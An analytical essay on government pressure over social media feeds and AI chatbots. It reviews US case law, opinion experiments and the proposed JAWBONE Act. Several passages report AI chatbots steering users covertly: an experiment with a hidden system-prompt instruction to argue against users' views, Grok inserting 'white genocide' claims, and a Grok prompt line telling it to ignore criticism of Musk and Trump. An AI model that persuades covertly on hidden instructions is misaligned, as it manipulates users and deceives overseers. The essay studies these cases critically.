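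Readers have rights of their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' right to receive the material. A chatbot's user is in a similar position, whether or not the model or its maker counts as a speaker. Because she asked the question herself, she has a closer connection to the source than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who claimed a right to hear anyone the platforms had silenced. But she would still have to show that an official caused the answer she received, and she has even less evidence than someone whose post was demoted.

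Congress could protect developers without waiting for the courts, and the JAWBONE Act, a 2026 bill, has a clause on AI.

### Pressure to add a view

The informal censorship cases since 1963 have been about speech that officials wanted removed. An official may instead want something added, such as a paragraph praising the department's response in every answer about the flood. *Vullo* prohibits threats made "to punish or suppress" speech, and adding a paragraph does not obviously do either.

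There is a strong argument that the ban covers this too. The government generally cannot force a private speaker to carry its message. In 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them. Justice Sotomayor wrote in *Vullo* that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". So if Congress could not order a newspaper to print the department's praise, an official should not be able to get it printed by threatening the newspaper.

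Adding content is also hard to separate from removing it in practice. If a chatbot's answer runs to 200 words and 80 of them describe the department's achievements, fewer are left for criticism.

One objection to banning coerced additions is that many requests to add something are useful and welcome. A health agency may want chatbots to give the number of a crisis line, and an election office may want them to give the right polling date. Those requests are lawful as long as they come without a threat, so the ban would not affect them. The harder problem is that someone has to sue to enforce the ban. For a chatbot, the plaintiff would probably be the developer, whose claim is easiest if a court accepts that the answers, or at least the guidelines behind them, are the company's speech.

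American law does have one rule aimed at hidden official messages. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised publicity or propaganda. In 2005 its auditors found that the Education Department had broken this rule by paying a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote the president's schools policy without telling his audience. The rule might cover an agency that paid a developer to put the same praise in a chatbot's answers, but it would not cover an official who got the developer to do so with a phone call, because a call costs the agency almost nothing.

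## 2023 to 2026: experiments on how far feeds and chatbots move opinion

An official who gets a platform to demote posts about a flood, or a developer to add praise of the minister to a chatbot's answers, gains little if this doesn't change what people think or know. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether such changes affect people by altering volunteers' feeds and chatbots and then surveying them. Changes in ranking have greatly altered what people see but have had small or undetectable effects on what they think. Chatbots have changed people's views much more, but mainly in long political conversations.

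### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on live Facebook and Instagram feeds. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings, according to Princeton SPIA's announcement *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023.

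Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months. Some got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

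In a second experiment, Guess's team removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Those users saw far less political news, and by the end they knew less about the news. Their opinions again stayed the same. More of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance people lost accurate information.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes a third change, in which researchers cut what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, from the same project, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut posts from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%. They also found no effect, even among the people who had been seeing the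 most of them.

UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney, puts that 70% reduction at only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. Seeing three fewer posts a day probably didn't change many people's politics in three months.

### The dispute over the emergency changes

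The ordinary Facebook feed changed during these experiments because Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures after the vote to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment on chronological feeds. Guess's team had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

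Their criticism weakens the idea that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, because people with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy posts and their views still did not shift. Rizoiu fairly objects that in the later experiment Meta had already cleaned up the comparison group's feeds, so the researchers could measure only the effect of cleaning them a little more. He also notes that 12 of that paper's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees and that every measurement ran through Meta's systems.

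The emergency changes also show how quickly a company can act. Within weeks, Meta apparently cut the reach of a category of news sources among all users by about a quarter. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

### Reordering posts on X

Researchers have since run experiments without a platform's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reorders X's "For You" feed as it loads. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. The ten-day study was completed by 1,256 people.

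Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, ratings rose by 2.1 points when the extension demoted hostile posts and fell by 2.5 points when it promoted them. The researchers estimate that American attitudes take about three years to shift that far. The margin of error for each effect nearly included zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. About three-quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience of X.

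When the extension added an average of 11 hostile posts a day, the effect was about as large as when it demoted an average of 85. If that result holds, adding posts may be the more efficient way to steer a feed. Pressure to add posts is also the kind American courts have addressed least.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) ran much longer, testing five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 election on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ, and social scientists often call an effect of 0.2 small. The browser extension that reordered the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones still saw the platforms' own rankings there. Changing the rankings on every device might have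 had a larger effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiments on hostile posts measured how Americans feel about each other's parties. A government is more likely to care about opinions on a war, a prosecution or a policy. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues asked about these in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023 they paid X users to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

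Among those who had been using the chronological feed, the ones who switched to the algorithm moved in a conservative direction:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

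People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm shifted their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other side did not change. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in any of these views.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and kept seeing their posts whichever feed they used. This could also explain why Guess's team found no effect when it switched off Facebook's ranking, since the ranking might already have influenced users. Leaving a platform altogether may do more. In another of the 2020 experiments, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research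 studies*, researchers paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook reduced people's reported net votes for Trump, though the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The evidence from X is good but not conclusive. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. The shift also came mostly from Republicans and independents, who were more inclined to agree with what the algorithm promoted.

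If the explanation is right, though, a few weeks of altered ranking could have lasting effects. Even if a judge ordered an official to stop pressing a platform and the platform restored the old weights, users would still be following the accounts the altered feed had recommended.

### Changing what people hear about

A government can keep people from learning about a flood without improving their opinion of the minister, and a survey on party loyalty would not detect this.

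The evidence that ranking changes what people hear about is stronger than the evidence that it changes their opinions. In 2021 Facebook changed its ranking to make political and civic news less visible. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that this had an immediate, very large and lasting effect on the political share of people's feeds, though a share can also change because people see more of everything else. On X, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. William Brady, who worked on a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky, concludes in Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) that ranking shapes people's information environment more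 reliably than it shapes their own actions.

The experiment that removed reshared posts showed that what people see affects what they know. It may also affect which issues they think are important. The X users who came to rank immigration and crime higher did not change parties, but a politician who campaigns on those issues would welcome the shift. The keyword study of TikTok after its change of owners measured exposure, not opinion.

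### One conversation with a chatbot

Chatbots can argue with people directly, and do so very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

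| Persuader | Shift compared with a chat about something else | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Further coaching, including practice against the AI, did not significantly improve their results. In the last experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity.

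AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. Its lead disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were poor at telling them apart. A ministry with a weak case on the flood could therefore persuade people by using a chatbot that kept producing claims.

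When the researchers contacted people again, a median of ten months later, the effect of one chat with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. The effect of the human persuaders had disappeared.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Before the 2024 US election, Trump supporters who chatted for about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards her, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*. Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump.

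Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to the companies that build the models, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for. An official who can pressure them could gain some of that influence.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in these experiments have agreed to discuss politics. In ordinary use, an official trying to sway opinion would have to rely on the chatbot to bring up politics itself, which is hard to do discreetly. In May 2025, for example, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once.

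For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot similar to the commercial ones and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic at the end.

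Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated a question about payments of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot proposal, covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for covert argument runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on the vote could be zero.

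One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Its arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. But people whose chatbots had more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded, so rarity does not fully explain the difference.

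Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent to manipulation. It would be a weaker deterrent to a government that had pressed every large developer at once, since dissatisfied users would have no unaffected chatbot to switch to.

### State media in training data

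A government can also influence chatbots without contacting their makers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, conclude from six studies that government control of the press already affects models' answers through their training data. In two audits of commercial models, they found that questions in Chinese produced more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English.

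That comparison alone would not prove the point, since Chinese speakers write plenty of text that is not state media. But models have a lot of state media to learn from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. State media makes up a substantial part of all web data in some languages with little other text online, up to 17.8% for Uyghur, which is spoken mainly in western China.

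This route needs no threat or phone call, so the law on jawboning doesn't apply to it. But developers abroad may filter out state media. The researchers measured models' answers, and nobody has shown how much those answers change users' opinions. In one respect, though, conditions favor persuasion more than in the covert experiment, because a person who asks about China's leaders has chosen the subject.

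### What one point is worth in a close vote

Suppose that 10 million people vote in a referendum, and that 30% of them use a chatbot that covertly argues for one side. If the argument moves 1% of those 3 million users from No to Yes, Yes gains 30,000 votes and No loses 30,000. The change in the margin is:

2 × share of voters who use the chatbot × shift among users = 2 × 30% × 1 point = 0.6 points

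The chatbot could therefore reverse any result decided by fewer than 60,000 votes. Several assumptions could break this calculation:

- **The direction of argument.** The researchers' chatbot argued against each person's own view. A government would push everyone the same way, and people who already agree have no vote to change. If users are evenly split, the gain is about half as large, 30,000 votes or 0.3 points.
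- **The size of the effect.** One point is the best estimate, but the data are also consistent with nothing or with more than three points.
- **The amount of use.** Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and most people may give a chatbot fewer openings.
- **The subject.** The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have fixed views on it. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.
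- **Timing.** They surveyed people at the end of the eight weeks, and the effect may fade before a vote.
- **Secrecy.** If a newspaper exposes the instruction, the campaign could cost the government more votes than it gained.
- **Turnout.** The calculation treats answers to a survey as votes, and assumes that the people who change their minds actually go out and vote.

Even 0.3 points would occasionally be enough to change the result of an election. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.24 points, fewer than 12,000 votes out of about five million. But most elections are not that close, and a government would have to start the campaign without knowing whether the coming one would be.

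Open persuasion produces the same total shift with far fewer people. If one user in twenty had a single conversation that shifted votes by 21 points, the average shift across all users would again be about 1 point. Getting that many people to have the conversation is difficult. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

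### The closest designs and what is still untested

| Experiment | Length of the change | How it resembles state steering | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | A hidden instruction in the system prompt | Argued against each user's own view, on one subject |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About 7 weeks | A real feed that favoured one side | Users knew which feed they had |
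| Piccardi and colleagues | 1 week | Demotion and promotion that most users did not notice | Very short, and concerned with hostility, not policy |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | 6 months | Several platforms at once | Meant to reduce hostility, not to help one side |

None of these experiments tested a hidden change that favoured one side on several services for years, the combination that would worry people most. They also altered the feeds or chatbots of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. A participant whose feed left out news of a flood could still hear about it from a neighbour, but if a government had the ranking changed for the whole country, the neighbour might not know either.

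*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Facebook experiments could not capture how ranking changes what people write. If posts criticising the minister never found an audience, some critics would stop writing them. This may be one of the larger effects of steady demotion, but an experiment on readers cannot measure it.

The chatbot experiments all tested added arguments. None tested omission, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the minister fluently but leaves out the flood. Users would find that much harder to notice than an unexpected paragraph about basic income. Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, and they acknowledge that changing a model's training, or the sources it draws on, could have larger effects. Nearly all the participants in these studies lived in democracies with a free press,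 so the results are weak evidence about countries where the government also controls the television news.

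## 2026: the JAWBONE Act and other proposed safeguards

Republicans and Democrats in Congress both object to jawboning, mostly when the other party does it. Republicans complain about the Biden administration's emails to platforms about Covid, and Democrats complain about Brendan Carr's threats to broadcasters. A few senators have criticised their own side. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called Carr's remark about Jimmy Kimmel "dangerous as hell" and warned that such threats would end badly for conservatives (Calvert 2026, *The JAWBONE Act*).

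On June 11, 2026, Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act, or JAWBONE Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) describes it as a response to the Covid dispute and the Kimmel affair. The committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on September 16, with three Democrats joining the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The full Senate and the House must still pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or it will lapse.

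*The JAWBONE Act*, a one-page summary from the Senate Commerce Committee, lists three obstacles for people whom federal officials have silenced. Companies rarely admit giving in to the government, an injunction is of little use once the official has left office, and the pressure is often secret. This is a fair account of what went wrong for the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

### What the bill would forbid

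The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act*, as its sponsors introduced it, would make it unlawful for a federal agency, officer or employee to coerce a broadcaster, an online service or an AI provider into a "content action", or to attempt to. Coercing means taking "a harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threatening one, or implying that one is possible. Judges would consider eight factors:

- the wording and tone of the message
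- whether the government has regulatory or enforcement power over the company
- whether the message mentioned adverse consequences
- whether it was private or public
- whether it included a disclaimer that it had no legal force
- whether it contained facts that could help the company decide
- whether its purpose was to help the company comply with existing law
- whether it led the company to act against its own policies.

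The first three come from the four-factor test that courts already use. The fourth factor in that test is whether the company felt threatened, which companies have reason to deny. The bill replaces it with whether the company broke its own policies, which is easier to check. Facebook, for example, had told the White House that the "disinfo dozen" were not breaking its rules before it began removing their posts. The new factor is less useful for ranking, because a platform can lower the weight of a reply without contradicting any policy.

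The bill leaves judges to decide how much each factor counts and sometimes whether it weighs for or against finding coercion. For example, a private message is harder for outsiders to object to, but a public threat can also frighten other companies. The disclaimer is the easiest factor to abuse. Volokh sensibly advises officials to make clear when a request carries no threat, but a careful official could add the same disclaimer to every veiled threat, so judges would have to read it alongside the rest of the message.

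For online services, a content action includes adding, altering, labelling or removing information, suspending a user, changing a moderation policy, and changing how a recommendation system presents information. This covers both ways of burying the post about the flood (the multiplier of 0.5 and the lower weight for replies). It also covers promotion, which would remove most of the doubt that *Vullo* left about threats made to get speech added. For AI systems, a content action means adding, altering or removing information that the system generates or provides, or limiting someone's use of the system.

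An official could break this law even if the company refused to comply. He would be liable if he acted to obtain a content action, or if a reasonable person would think he had. By passing it, Congress would choose something close to Lakier's intent test over the force test that protected the borough in the New Hope billboard case.

Under three exceptions, an agency may act under a warrant, direct how a service works when the agency itself is using it, or act as part of a lawful investigation or law enforcement that does not violate the First Amendment. The introduced text allowed enforcement of federal or state law. According to Roll Call, the version the committee adopted in September allows enforcement of only federal law, so a federal official could not excuse a threat by citing a state statute. The official has to prove that an exception applies.

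### Damages, evidence and who pays

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation could sue the agency or the official and recover compensatory damages and legal costs, but not punitive damages. The availability of damages would be the largest change for people in Rosado's position. She got an injunction, but no court has compensated her for the year her group was offline. Plaintiffs seeking damages for past losses also do not have to show that officials will repeat their conduct, the requirement that defeated the *Murthy* plaintiffs.

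Cruz said the bill would give standing to people who believe the government harmed their speech, according to Roll Call. Congress can create a right to sue, but it cannot remove the Constitution's requirement of a real injury caused by the defendant, as the Supreme Court emphasised in 2021 in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. If a department threatens a platform and the platform refuses, the platform may be able to sue, but the author whose post stayed up cannot. If the platform gives in and demotes the post, the author still has to show that the department caused the demotion.

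The bill would make this connection easier to prove. When the government asks a judge to dismiss a case for lack of standing or of a plausible claim, the judge could let the plaintiff demand evidence for 30 days and extend that period once by up to 30 days. Sixty days might be enough to find an email from a named official, but it is a short time to learn why a post lost rank on a platform that constantly changes its software. The judge could also refuse to let the plaintiff demand evidence.

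The bill would also let state attorneys general sue on behalf of their residents. The Supreme Court does not normally let a state represent its citizens against the federal government, so the courts might not accept this clause.

Under the bill, officials could not claim immunity because they believed the speech was unprotected. Bondi, for instance, could not escape liability just by showing that she sincerely regarded posts about ICE agents as doxing. The bill does not expressly abolish qualified immunity, the defence that protected Vullo, but it would put federal officials on notice that the ban covers attempted coercion and pressure over feed ranking and AI.

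The Justice Department would represent any employee who wanted its help. The government would pay any award against the employee unless a court found that they had acted in a "willful and wanton" way, in which case the employee would have to pay the award and repay the cost of the defence. These terms are reasonable for a junior official who followed instructions, but taxpayers would usually pay, and the Justice Department might itself have made the threat.

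### The public log

Agencies would have to record communications to these companies about what the companies carry or their moderation policies. This would cover phone calls and conversations as well as email, whether or not the message contained a threat. Each agency would send its records to a government portal at least every 120 days. The White House science office would publish a searchable summary of each record and identify any explicit or implied request for a content action.

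The log could help more people than the right to sue. Someone who suspects that a platform has demoted her posts about a flood could search the log for that subject and find that a government department had asked for the demotion.

The log has several weaknesses. It would depend heavily on officials reporting their own calls. It covers what officials tell companies, so a company's offer to amplify whatever the White House wants would not need its own entry. Agencies may leave out classified material and anything covered by the bill's exceptions, and the science office may redact what freedom-of-information law lets it withhold. The 120 days between reports are also long in an election year. If the log had existed in 2026, an agency that reported on August 31 would not have had to report again until December 29, eight weeks after the midterm elections.

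The bill includes some checks. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, would audit the records every two years, partly to see whether agencies were wrongly excluding messages. The senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's commerce committee would see the unredacted log at least once a year, and companies could file complaints through the same website. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in his first week back in office.

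### Four cases

| What happens | Does the ban apply? | Does the log record it? |
|---|---|---|
| A department emails a platform to ask it to demote posts about the flood | Only if the email implies a penalty | Yes, if the sender reports it |
| The attorney general publicly demands that Apple remove an app | Probably | Yes, unless the department treats it as law enforcement |
| An agency that buys a chatbot requires changes to its answers | Not for the agency's own chatbot, possibly for the public's | Not for the agency's own chatbot |
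| The president threatens a platform on social media | Doubtful against the president | Doubtful |

A department's polite email asking a platform to demote posts is lawful under the bill, as it is now. If the department were about to rule on the platform's merger, a judge might find an implied threat, since the department's power and the privacy of the message would both count. The log would give the post's author the date of the request. She would still need the platform's records to show that it had demoted her post, and the bill does not require platforms to keep or disclose such records.

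The bill is best suited to cases like Bondi's demand to Apple over ICEBlock. Federal law defines an "interactive computer service" broadly enough to include an app store. Bondi had the power to prosecute, had already warned the app's developer, and called her own message a demand. Under the bill, the government would have to prove that it was conducting a lawful investigation and that its demand did not violate the First Amendment.

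An agency may choose the system prompt for its own staff's chatbot, because the bill's exception for official use covers it. If the agency demanded that the vendor's public chatbot follow the same instructions or lose the contract, the exception should not apply, and a judge could treat the lost contract as an unfavourable action. The bill does not address a third case, in which the agency requests a change only to its own copy but the company changes the model everyone uses. The log would also omit the agency's request.

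The bill would probably not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth wanted the company to drop limits on how the military could use Claude, not to change the answers Claude gives the public.

**The president.** In 1982 the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue a president for damages over his official acts, at least unless Congress explicitly allows it. The bill probably does not allow it, because it refers to any "officer or employee of the United States" without mentioning the president, and courts rarely read such general words to include him. A plaintiff could sue the agencies that carried out his threat. The bill's definition of an agency includes the Executive Office of the President, so White House staff who sent emails like Flaherty's would also be covered. But if the president posts that a platform will face an investigation unless it buries criticism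 of the flood response, and the platform complies that evening, there will be no agency action to sue over.

### Gaps in the bill

The ban does not mention promises. A judge could still treat an offer of leniency as a threat, as the Supreme Court did in *Vullo*, because it implies a penalty for refusing. An offer of something new, such as a large contract, is harder to treat as a threat. An official could take part in a company's weekly meetings and recommend multipliers without threatening anyone. The Fifth Circuit would have called this significant encouragement, but the bill would only require the official to log it.

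The ban is also limited to federal officials. It would not apply to the Missouri attorney general who wrote to AI companies about a ranking of presidents, or to Governor Newsom, who announced a review of TikTok. People can already sue state officials under a civil rights law from 1871, though they face the same difficulties over immunity that the NRA did. The bill probably doesn't cover members of Congress either. It also doesn't cover foreign officials such as Thierry Breton or the Vietnamese ministry that demanded changes to Threads.

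The clause on AI is narrower than the one on platforms. Changing a moderation policy counts as a content action for a platform, but the list for AI systems does not mention policies. Suppose an official frightens a developer into rewriting its guidelines for raters so that they mark down criticism of the flood response. The plaintiff's lawyer would say that this alters the information the model generates. The government's lawyer would answer that Congress included policies in only one of the two lists. The plaintiff has the better argument, because changing a chatbot's future answers almost always requires changing something that shapes them, such as the guidelines for raters. Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words to the bill.

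A more serious problem is that the bill defines "information" as lawful expression protected by the First Amendment, and courts have not decided whether a chatbot's answers qualify. If courts rule that they don't, the ban on coercing AI providers would lose most of its effect, although the bill's sponsors clearly meant to protect chatbots. Congress could avoid this by protecting any lawful output, whether or not the First Amendment covers it. The definition could also exclude some forced promotion. The First Amendment does not protect the government's own speech, so an official who forced a platform to carry a government press release could argue that the release was not "information" under the bill.

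Even so, the bill would help in several cases that existing law does not cover. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) urges the Senate to pass it quickly and approves of its leaving officials free to inform, argue and respond to emergencies. NetChoice, the platforms' trade association, also welcomed the bill. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) mocks some of the premises behind the bill but judges the text "not bad". Calvert expects the bill to be a significant step but not to end jawboning by officials.

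### Cantwell's objection

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, supported a remedy for people whose speech the government had restricted but worried about the bill's effect on AI safety. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She argued that the employee could not rely on the bill's exception for enforcing federal law, because there are no federal standards for AI, and that someone could sue. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to work with her on the AI provisions after the vote. He had already said that the bill would deny officials the "phony pretense of safety or national security".

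Cruz is mostly right about the text. A request is not coercion unless it carries or implies a threat, and the Energy Department employee in the example only asks. Federal law also already restricts some information about enrichment, so the exception might apply. But Cantwell's concern about caution is reasonable, because an expert who is unsure what "implying" an unfavourable action means may decide not to call, even if the government would pay for her defence. Cantwell's office warned in a September 17 statement, carried by Targeted News Service, that the bill could discourage contact between federal experts and AI companies about catastrophic risks. A public log entry about a dangerous answer could also tell people which model to ask, though careful redaction should prevent that.

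Her amendment would have removed the references to AI providers and abolished the portal. The committee rejected it 15 to 13. It was right to keep the AI provisions, because a request to make a chatbot kinder to a minister can look much like a safety request, and the log would let outsiders tell them apart. A better fix would be an exception for requests about a short list of dangers, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons, with a confidential log that members of both parties could read.

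The amendment would also have required a judge to find that any consent decree under the bill was in the public interest. That requirement deserved more support. It would have been a useful check when the two sides already agreed, as they did in *Missouri v. Biden*, especially since settlements under the bill could include money.

The objection would matter less if Congress passed an AI safety law, because requests made to enforce it would fall under the exception. Congress did not appear close to passing one. Everett and Gold reported on September 29 that Senate negotiations had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October, Cantwell published principles for a federal framework that would give the government a role in testing models, Roll Call reported (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

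### The Schmitt and Paul bills

Eric Schmitt, the Missouri Republican who filed the lawsuit that became *Murthy* when he was the state's attorney general, wants to put pressure on the platforms instead. His bill would remove Section 230 protection from platforms that make content decisions based on government communications, unless those communications have a legitimate law enforcement or national security purpose. Cruz promised to include the bill in the committee's next session on legislation.

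Schmitt's bill would give platforms a reason to refuse government requests, because they would lose legal protection by complying. Facebook could have told the White House in 2021 that its lawyers would not allow it to act on the request. But the bill would punish the company that officials had threatened, not the officials. It might also discourage platforms from acting on useful tips from officials. India does the reverse, removing a platform's legal protection if it ignores government notices, but either rule gives officials a new way to threaten platforms. Under Schmitt's bill, a hostile administration could accuse a platform of having obeyed the previous one and offer to drop the matter in return for a feed more favorable to it.

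The 2023 version of the Free Speech Protection Act, introduced by Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, would forbid federal employees to ask or encourage platforms to suppress protected speech, including by limiting its reach, and would let people sue. Agencies would also have to publish regular reports on their communications with platforms, which would serve much the same purpose as the JAWBONE Act's log. Paul's ban on requests would close the gap over encouragement, but it repeats the main fault of Judge Doughty's injunction by prohibiting ordinary persuasion. A health official could break the law by asking a platform to review a false claim about a vaccine.

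### Rules for officials who contact companies

An agency does not need a new law to set rules for its own contacts with companies. It could require staff to make requests in writing, give a legal basis or state that there is none, and keep a copy. The most useful rule would bar anyone who decides whether to fine a company or approve its merger from asking it to change what it shows. Breton's letter to Musk, Ferguson's letter to Apple and Carr's remarks about Kimmel would all have broken this rule.

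Agencies can abandon internal rules as quickly as they adopt them. In 2024 the Justice Department published procedures for the FBI's warnings to platforms about foreign influence operations. In February 2025 Bondi disbanded the FBI task force that had handled much of this work. A president who wants to steer feeds can withdraw the rules, or leave them in place and ask a party donor or sympathetic activist to pressure the platforms. The rules work best on officials who are overzealous but not determined to get around them, which probably describes many of the people in the Covid emails.

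### Disclosure by the companies

Companies could report every request from an official, written or oral, to change a post, a rule or a ranking, and say what they did in response. Meta's account of Vietnam's demand about Threads is a good model. Under such a rule, the list of commitments that Facebook sent to the White House in March 2021 would have become public more than a year before the lawsuit began.

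Companies could also tell affected users about the government's involvement. If Facebook had added one sentence to its notice to Rosado, saying that the government had contacted the company about her group, she would have known whom to sue. Some companies have given copies of takedown requests to Lumen, a Harvard archive that lets researchers read the originals, but X stopped doing so in 2023.

A company that fears an official will also be afraid to report him. Governments can make requests confidential by law, as India does with its blocking orders, and officials can avoid making anything that looks like a request. Disclosure by companies would be most useful alongside a government log like the JAWBONE Act's. A request that appeared in only one record would reveal an omission in the other, so hiding it would require both sides to leave it out. This is easier when the company wants something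 from the government.

### Published rules and system prompts

Some AI developers already publish guidelines or instructions for their chatbots. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" episode. Publication can help outsiders spot biased instructions. In February 2025, before that episode, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line.

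If a government got a flattering sentence into a published system prompt, journalists would read it. The government could instead press the company for a small change to the training feedback or to the list of websites the chatbot may search, which would have a similar effect without altering the published text. The company could also run a different prompt from the one it publishes.

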